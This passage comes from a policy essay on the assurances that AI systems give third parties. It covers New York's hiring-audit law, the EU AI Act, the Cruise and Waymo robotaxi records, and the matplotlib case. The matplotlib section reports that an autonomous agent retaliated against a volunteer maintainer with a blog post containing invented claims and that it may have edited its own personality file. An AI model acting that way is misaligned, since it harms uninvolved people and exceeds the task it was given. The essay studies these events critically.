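DCWP has since become more aggressive in general, but there is little sign of a crackdown on hiring software. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over early in 2026, and the mayor gave the department more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacted them. But Washington Legal Foundation's August review had described enforcement of Local Law 144 as "quiet" and mentioned no penalties.

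Levine can issue subpoenas. If his department used them to ask employers how they weigh their scores, it could learn what no applicant or researcher can find out from a website. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare. Whether recruitment software counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, which is close to the test *Null Compliance* recommends. The Act makes an exception for software that performs only minor or preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people. An employer probably could not avoid the Act just by giving an applicant's score slightly less weight.

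Three articles matter most to decision subjects. As adopted in 2024, they require the following:

| | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Any organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people | Tell those people that it is using the system |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it |
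| Article 86 | The organisation that made the decision | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the person asks |

Article 27 is the closest of these to an environmental impact assessment. The organisation must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It must then send the results to a regulator. A city that scores welfare applicants has to do this, but a private company that screens job applicants usually does not.

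None of the three articles requires anyone to consult the people affected. The Act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment, but this is only advice. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, though other laws may entitle workers to more. These provisions would not have given Amsterdam's Participation Council a right to be heard or a veto.

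Unlike New York's law, Article 86 gives applicants a right to an explanation of an individual decision. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Connecticut's legislators considered requiring employers to give the core reasons for a rejection but dropped the idea. The experiments on perceived fairness are a reason for caution about such explanations, since a fair employer and an unfair one can both blame a lack of experience. An explanation would be more useful if it gave the applicant a specific claim to dispute, such as that she lacks a qualification she actually has.

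Most of these rights do not exist yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. Articles 26 and 27 are among the postponed rules. (Article 50, which requires some systems to reveal that they are AI, was not postponed in the same way.)

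It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a separate chapter on enforcement, which would normally apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed. The date may make little practical difference, because someone who doesn't know that software assessed her has no reason to ask for an explanation, and Article 26 doesn't require anyone to tell her until December 2027.

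### The five questions

New York's assurances reach few applicants, because an employer can comply by posting them where hardly anyone looks. Article 26 of the European law should do better, since it requires organisations to inform affected people directly. The New York law is stronger on paper about timing, because it requires ten business days' notice and the European law sets no minimum for applicants. Ten business days is long enough to decide not to apply, but someone who needs a job may not feel free to make that choice, particularly if most employers in her field use similar software.

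Outsiders can check little beyond the arithmetic in the published summary. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the supplier, but one of them chooses and pays the auditor. According to *Null Compliance*, even auditors typically cannot see the supplier's model or training data. Newspapers could rank factories by toxic releases because the government put every report in one database, but New York has no such database of bias audits.

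An applicant has almost no influence over how an employer screens her, but the public had some influence over the rules. DCWP held two hearings and revised its drafts in response to comments. The agency lists employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups among the commenters. After the first round, it gave the definition of a covered tool "greater focus", among other changes. The law may also have influenced employers directly. One told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though that helps applicants only if its recruiters are less biased than its software.

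An employer that violates Local Law 144 pays the fine to the city. The law gives the applicant no compensation, though she keeps any right she already had to sue for discrimination. An audit showing an impact ratio of 0.67 could be useful evidence in such a lawsuit, so employers have the strongest reason to withhold the audits that would help her most.

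## Driverless taxis and the people who share the street with them

A pedestrian cannot choose which cars drive down her street, whereas a job applicant who objects to screening software can apply somewhere else. When a driverless taxi company claims that its cars are safe, it is therefore addressing pedestrians as much as passengers. But crashes are easier to notice than mistakes in screening, so researchers can count them, divide by the miles driven and compare the result with the record of human drivers.

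Cruise and Waymo both made such claims in San Francisco. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, lost its permit in October 2023 after failing to give a full account of one crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published crash data up to June 2026. Its cars injured far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would be expected to injure over the same distance.

### What Cruise left out

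On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She was critically injured but survived.

Cruise says that its car could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, and a human driver might have hit her too. But the car then dragged her because of a software error that could happen again, so the dragging was the most important fact about the crash for anyone else crossing the street.

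The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response for Cruise and General Motors, and Luu has published a condensed version of its report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement after the impact and had played only part of the video. The firm found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video at its meetings with regulators. But Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss.

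Some Cruise employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were to brief regulators the next day. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials.

Cruise treated the public worse than it treated the regulators. It showed journalists an incomplete video because its leaders were intent on proving that a human driver had caused the crash, and it never corrected the account it gave them. A spokesman wrote to colleagues that they had "no obligation to share anything with the press". He may have been right about the law, but residents had no meetings with Cruise and depended on the press for information.

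### What the omission cost

That July, Cruise had bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers". Residents who believed the company's claims assumed they would hear about it if a Cruise car caused serious harm.

Once a resident learned that Cruise had left things out, she had to discount its earlier reassurances as well as its future ones. The earlier ones were weaker evidence of safety than they had seemed, just as a safety certificate is weaker evidence if the operator can take the check three times and publish only a pass.

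The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Intent would matter more to a prosecutor than to a pedestrian, who learns no more from a carelessly incomplete report than from a deliberately incomplete one. The conclusion also looks generous in retrospect, because Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

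The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023, and the company then took its cars off the road nationwide. Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. The fines were small by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine from the California Public Utilities Commission, offered $75,000, and settled for $112,500. It also paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and $500,000 in the criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

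### Waymo's crash data

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the injury crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes that injured someone, by type | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per 100 million miles | Human drivers, per 100 million miles |
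|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 2.6 | 34 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 3.3 | 24 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 2.9 | 16 |

The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Seven pedestrian crashes is a small number, so luck could explain some of the difference, but not most of it. With 95% confidence, the fleet's true average is no higher than about 14, which would still be 84% below the human figure. This assumes the human figure is right.

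To calculate that figure, Waymo takes crashes from police records and mileage from state estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Finally, it raises the number of injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

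That last step is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every injury that anyone alleges, but it raises the expected number of pedestrian crashes from about 63 to 93. Waymo's seven crashes are 93% fewer than expected with the adjustment and 89% fewer without it. The adjustment matters more for claims about absolute numbers. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The 841 is its central estimate of injury crashes avoided, which would be about 510 without the adjustment. Waymo could fairly have said "about 841 crashes", but the data do not support "at least".

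### Who checked the figures

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

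The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. By Waymo's own count, it has 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

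IIHS still had to get the mileage from Waymo. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, and only Waymo volunteers that information. IIHS therefore could not calculate crash rates for other companies, such as Cruise and Zoox.

Street safety campaigners object that human drivers are too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a pedestrian might reasonably expect a machine to do better. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with an alert, sober driver, but it says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. According to Quartz (2026), other analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the data has much snow.

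The standard of comparison matters less if other people cause most of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. It found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

### School buses, floods and roadworks

A crash count leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Drivers in the United States must wait while the bus's red lights are flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one with a student still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025).

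In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had passed stopped school buses. Its software is designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how it predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the school bus's way, so the car drove on. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a correction between November 5 and 17. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo had announced the correction, and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at the beginning and end of the day.

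In December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. A manufacturer must normally notify owners of a recall, but Waymo owns all its cars, so there were no outside owners to notify. Parents in Austin had no legal right to be notified, although their children were the people at risk.

More recalls followed in 2026. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 systems because the cars could drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). The next recall covered 3,871 systems that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six such events in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on May 18 seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. It restricted freeway driving again and began to resume it on June 25. Waymo's comparison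 with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, so a crash in one of these zones would not have affected the results.

The comparison also excludes harm without a collision. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) lists incidents in which the cars blocked traffic. If a stationary taxi delays an ambulance, crash data will not include the patient. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a cyclist falling while swerving around it, because police records would not list the car.

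In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against an empty Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. The crash closely resembled the one that ruined Cruise. Within days Waymo and the police released details, including that the taxi had slowed down, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, praised the company's transparency. But a company has good reason to release the details when its car performed well. Waymo's description of the school bus fault is better evidence of openness because it was embarrassing, though recall law required the company to file it.

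### How many miles would prove a low death rate?

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to demonstrate anything about them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are safer than human drivers, who killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. They used the same reasoning as the earlier bound from failure-free encounters, with miles in place of encounters:

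n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F),

where C is the confidence level and F is the failure rate per mile. With C = 0.95 and F = 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove this by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

They were writing when Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and added 50.7 million in the next three months. At that rate, it would have passed 275 million in the first half of July and could drive another 275 million in about 16 months.

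But the formula requires miles without any deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled. Waymo seems blameless in both cases, but leaving these deaths out would bias the comparison in its favour, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless.

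With some deaths, the required distance is the one over which a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have so few deaths only 5% of the time:

| Deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If the number of deaths stays at two, Waymo would reach the required distance around the end of 2027 at its present pace. This estimate is rough because the figure of 1.09 is a national average that includes freeways and motorcycles. It also counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, so a fair standard for a single fleet would be somewhat easier to meet. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It does have one for crashes that caused a serious injury or death, with about 3 compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers.

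Even 578 million miles of driving would measure only how safe the fleet has been in the past. Those miles combine many versions of the software, and a single update introduced the school bus fault into cars that already had an excellent record. A pedestrian needs to know how safe the current version is, and that version may have driven only a few million miles.

### San Francisco's objections

San Francisco and its residents could not refuse the taxis, because in California that decision belongs to two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run cars without drivers, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission considered whether to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares throughout the city at any hour. The city's transport agencies objected, as did the fire chief, whose department had recorded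 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. Members of the public spoke for hours. The commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one.

Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers. It would have had to wait years for enough data on deaths. Injuries are much more common, and by Kalra and Paddock's formula fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet injures people less often than human drivers do. A peer-reviewed comparison covering 7.1 million Waymo miles appeared in 2024, so the commission could have waited for that evidence without stopping the technology for a decade. But if Waymo's cars were already safer, human drivers would have hit more people with each month of delay.

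About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The city had rightly warned about emergency vehicles, but it had to persuade the state to act, and it still cannot act on its own. After Waymos hit animals in the city, Supervisor Jackie Fielder urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate where they live, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

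A local vote would give residents the veto that Amsterdam's welfare recipients never had, but they might vote for reasons that have little to do with safety. By Waymo's figures, if a city banned the company's taxis after one killed a cat, and people drove the same trips themselves, the city could expect more injured pedestrians. The state also has a reasonable argument that a taxi should not need a separate permit for each city it enters. Narrower powers might serve residents better. For example, a fire department could close streets to driverless cars, or a school district could keep them away from its buses until the company has fixed a known fault.

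### The five questions

Anyone can look up Waymo's data, but most pedestrians will not. The school bus recall shows that pedestrians may learn of a fault only from a school district or a newspaper.

San Francisco had driverless taxis before it had evidence about them. A city where Waymo arrives now can first examine the record from five other places, so it is better off if its streets and weather are similar to theirs.

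Outsiders can check Waymo's claims better than any other assurance about an AI system described so far. Federal crash reports use one format for every company, as the toxics inventory does for factories, and a false report can lead to prosecution. But the published reports can omit important details. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the one on the Tempe crash, in which the exact date and street names are blanked out. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and a download with the day and location of its crashes, but it could stop publishing both if its record got worse. IIHS argues that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every company to report its mileage would be an obvious improvement.

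Residents had a hearing but no vote in the permit decision. Afterward, they had influence mainly through evidence of specific faults, such as the Austin district's record of its buses.

The DMV's power to suspend permits was the strongest remedy, and the suspension cost Cruise far more than its fines did. The fines went to governments, and the injured woman had to make her own claim. News reports in 2024 put her settlement with Cruise at $8 million or more.

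## Software agents that act on strangers: the matplotlib case

A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi can find out which company runs it, but Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, could not find out who was running the software agent that published an attack on him in February 2026. The operator eventually wrote to him anonymously, and he could not verify most of the message.

### The attack and the search for its operator

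Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review software. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) explains that AI tools had flooded the project with poor proposals, so the project accepted new code only from people who could show they understood it.

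On February 10 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. An AI agent was running the account through OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He had set the task as an exercise for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself.

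The next day the agent published a roughly 1,100-word blog post about him and linked to it in the discussion of the code. In the post, it accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his "little fiefdom", used his past work and personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI agent because the account identified itself as one, so he did not have to fear that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. But he did not know who had set the agent up, which model it used, or whether anyone had ordered the post. No company could switch the agent off, because OpenClaw runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.

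Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post but not to his reply. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It later retracted the article.

A reader showed Shambaugh how to analyse the account's public activity. He reported on The Shamblog that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. The public record included no messages between the agent and its operator.

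The operator came forward about six days after the attack. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. They said they had not ordered the post or read it before it was published. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no company could see everything the agent did.

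The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

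### How autonomous was the agent?

In his last post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent was responsible.

He attributes the agent's behavior mainly to the file that defined its personality, which the operator sent him. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" if it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing down had appeared. The operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made it more combative over time.

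Others were more doubtful. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but that an operator could very easily tell an agent to do it. The news site 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An early study that Shambaugh cites estimated that people were behind 54% of the activity there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* says that the agent "allegedly" published the post, and lists the agent's operator and model as unidentified.

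Shambaugh's evidence that software wrote the post is much stronger than the evidence that nobody ordered it. The agent worked through the night, published two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, and wrote in a style typical of AI. All this would be just as likely if the operator had sent it a one-line order to hit back. The evidence against an order is mostly the operator's word and a personality file that the operator could have invented. One line of the operator's message reads "I did tell it what to say", though the lines around it suggest that a "not" is missing.

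Some independent evidence supports the operator's account. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were running it. But an operator who had ordered the attack would also have had good reason to deny it, so the denial itself is not an informative assurance. Odds of almost four to one that the operator did not order the attack seem too high.

Whether the agent acted on orders matters for prevention, though Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the rest of us, because harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. If the agent acted without orders, a rule that someone must approve any post about a named person might have stopped it, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

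### What companies and researchers document

Nobody knows how often agents harm strangers. Matias (2026) was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Researchers have instead studied what agent developers tell the public.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. For 21, it found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is AI. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally leave this disclosure to their customers. Only seven agents had published stable technical identifiers that let websites recognise them. Six used settings that made their traffic look like an ordinary person's browsing.

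The index is based on public documents, and the researchers did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their developers have not documented it, so the paper's claim that most agents "do not disclose" that they are AI is too strong. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and before European law required disclosure. It is weighted towards products from large companies, whereas a hobbyist assembled the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

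Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers. They recorded how clearly each document described certain features:

| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
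| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Ways to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(The fourth row adds up to 62 because the question did not apply to one document.)

Almost half of the documents clearly recognised that agents affect other people, but only one clearly described how anyone could challenge an action. That document was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a working agent.

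This contrast partly reflects the sample. A paper that introduces a test for coding agents has no reason to describe a complaints procedure, and none of the 46 research papers clearly did. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run. Only one person classified them, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Shi and DiFranzo also stress that companies may have unpublished safeguards. Researchers would have to study actual complaints, as Shi and DiFranzo recommend, to find out what happens to people who complain.

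### One wrongly sent email

Shambaugh called for rules that would identify agents, make operators liable and let people trace who owns an agent. Researchers have proposed more specific measures, and an invented example shows what each would add.

Suppose a letting agency tells a software agent to remind tenants who are behind with their rent. The agent confuses two people with similar names. It emails Clara Webb, who has never rented from the agency, at her work address, and threatens to report a debt of $1,800.

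1. Notice: a line at the top tells her that an AI agent wrote the email. She now knows that a simple mix-up is possible and that perhaps nobody at the agency has ever looked at her case.
2. Signed requests: the agent sent the email through a webmail site, and attached a digital signature to each request it made to that site. The site checks the signature against a key that the agent's developer has published. It can then tell that this product sent the email, and not an employee or an impostor.
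3. Action identifier: the email carries a reference number, which the agency can use to find the instruction, the tenant record and the time of sending.
4. Responsible party: the email names the letting agency as the organisation that must answer for it.
5. Correction: Webb quotes the number to a member of staff, without needing an account with the agency. The employee sees the mistake, cancels the demand and tells anyone else who received the false claim.

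Without the third step, an agency that sends thousands of emails might not be able to tell why it sent this one to Webb. Without the fourth, she would be in the same position as Shambaugh, who knew that an agent had written about him but not who was responsible. The fifth depends on the agency keeping its records long enough for Webb to complain.

The second step gives her less direct help, because a signature identifies the product that made a request but not the customer using it. In the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. If more agents did, an email service could add the notice when the operator had left it out.

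None of these steps can make Webb's colleagues forget an email they have already read. Shi and DiFranzo therefore argue for stronger checks before any action that is hard to reverse. The agency's software could pause before writing to an address not in its tenant records and show an employee the recipient and the claim. Asking the employee to approve every reminder would be less effective, because they would soon approve them without reading.

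### Agency law

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law recognises three parties: a principal, who wants something done; an agent, who does it for the principal; and a third party, who deals with the agent. They argue that computer scientists have mostly considered only the agent and its user.

If a human agent says whom she represents and has the authority to make a deal, the contract is between the principal and the third party. If she conceals the principal, the third party can hold her personally to the contract, which gives her a good reason to say whom she represents. A principal can also be bound by a deal it never authorised. For example, if a company gives someone a senior title and a business card, outsiders can rely on these even if the person exceeds the company's instructions.

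The third party can normally hold someone responsible, but not if an AI agent conceals its principal, because nobody can sue a piece of software or collect money from it. Riedl and Desai think that online shops already solve much of this problem by requiring a payment card before they complete a sale. The risk is greater where an agent can act without paying. For example, bots book restaurant tables to resell them, and the restaurant loses money if nobody comes. GitHub likewise let Rathbun propose code without requiring a payment card from its operator.

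Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to reveal whom they are acting for, as part of being honest. They warn that courts might otherwise hold the developers liable. Their paper is about commerce, so the contract rules it discusses would not settle a defamation claim. They also considered it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless goal would carry out a plan that openly harmed someone, but this is what happened to Shambaugh if Rathbun's operator told the truth.

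### Must the recipient of an agent's email be told?

In the European Union, providers must generally design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission describes providers broadly as the people who develop an AI system and put it into use or on the market. The requirement comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, six months after the attack on Shambaugh. Dent (2026) reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* that it was enforceable.

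The Act does not define "agent", and in April *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) noted that there was no official guidance on agents. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, less than two weeks before the article took effect, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The trade publication emailexpert reports that one example in the guidelines is an email from an AI agent to a person, which should have an AI notice at the top. The law firm Greenberg Traurig read the draft guidelines as covering anyone the agent contacts, not just the person who gave it instructions.

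The duty does not apply if it is obvious that the system is AI, though another law firm, William Fry, describes this exception as narrow. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the duty covers only direct communication. If an employee reads an agent's draft and sends it herself, the recipient is arguably dealing with the employee, and the provider may not have to ensure that the recipient is told about the AI. The guidelines are not binding, so courts could take a different view.

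A hobbyist's agent is harder to classify. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the draft guidelines' exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers, the people who use a system. The provider must still ensure that the agent identifies itself. But Rathbun's provider could be the programmers who wrote OpenClaw, or the operator who combined it with several models and a personality file. According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines also free platforms from deployers' duties if they merely carry AI content. That would probably include GitHub, which hosted the agent's account and was the one company Shambaugh could easily identify.

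Article 50 would have made little difference to him anyway. It requires a notice that the writer is AI, and he already knew that. It does not require the agent to name its operator.

### The case against universal disclosure

People sometimes have good reasons to send an agent without giving their names. A patient might want to compare prices for a sensitive treatment, or a tenant to ask about his rights before his landlord hears of it. Both could make the same enquiries anonymously by telephone. Detailed records of an agent's actions can also expose its user's private life, and only nine of the 63 documents in the audit clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

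But an operator can be traceable without being publicly named. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing who they were. A registry could also give each agent a number and disclose the operator's name only if a court ordered it. Businesses such as the letting agency have a much weaker claim to anonymity and could give their names.

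If people use AI to draft most of their emails and label all of them, recipients will stop reading the labels, much as users click through endless requests for approval. Labeling only the messages that nobody checked before they went out would be more informative. AKOS's requirement of direct communication is roughly in line with this approach.

The most serious objection is that fraudsters will ignore the rule, and that the rule may even help them. Suppose agents send 300 of every 1,000 messages that people receive from strangers. Without labels, there is a 30% chance that such a message comes from an agent. If 90% of the agents' messages are labelled, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled messages, or about 4%, come from agents. Recipients would reasonably become less suspicious of unlabelled messages, but those 30 would probably include most of the scams.

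A missing label therefore does not prove that a person is writing, but labels are still worth keeping. The other 270 messages may contain honest mistakes like the one about Webb's rent, and their recipients would benefit from knowing whether a person or software wrote them. A labelling requirement would also make concealment an offence that a regulator could punish without first proving fraud. The threat of punishment would not deter an operator whom nobody can find, so labels work best if someone can also trace the agent.

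Identifying agents could also lead people to reject them regardless of how well they work. Some commenters asked why Shambaugh had not accepted Rathbun's code if it was good. The project later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, and teaching beginners was a legitimate purpose for the task. But disclosure may help agents with a legitimate purpose. For example, a restaurant that blocks resellers' bots might welcome one that names the customer who wants the table.

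### The five questions

A notice in an email reaches the person who needs it, whereas New York employers can post their notices to job applicants on a website that few applicants visit. But an email notice does not help people whom an agent writes about and never contacts. Shambaugh saw the attack because the agent linked to it in the discussion, but an agent could have damaged his reputation on a site he never visited.

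The operator's explanation came six days too late to prevent any harm. Even a notice that complies with Article 50 arrives only with the message, so a stranger cannot object beforehand. Unlike a driverless taxi company, an agent's operator may not know in advance whom the agent will affect, so it is important that someone checks risky messages before they are sent.

Outsiders could use GitHub's public records to check when Rathbun was active, but they could not see the operator's instructions, the most important evidence about who was to blame. If the operator had kept complete records and shown them to an independent investigator, the denial would have been much more credible.

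Matplotlib's volunteers could refuse the agent's code but could not stop it from publishing. Websites can block agents that identify themselves, though it is much harder to block agents that imitate a person's browser. The operator could have shut Rathbun down at any time, but Shambaugh had to make his request in public and hope the operator would read it.

The only remedy he received was a conditional apology. He could perhaps have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub hand over the account's details, but this would have been expensive, and the details might have been false. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an identifiable company.

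## The Hugging Face break-in and what AI developers tell the public

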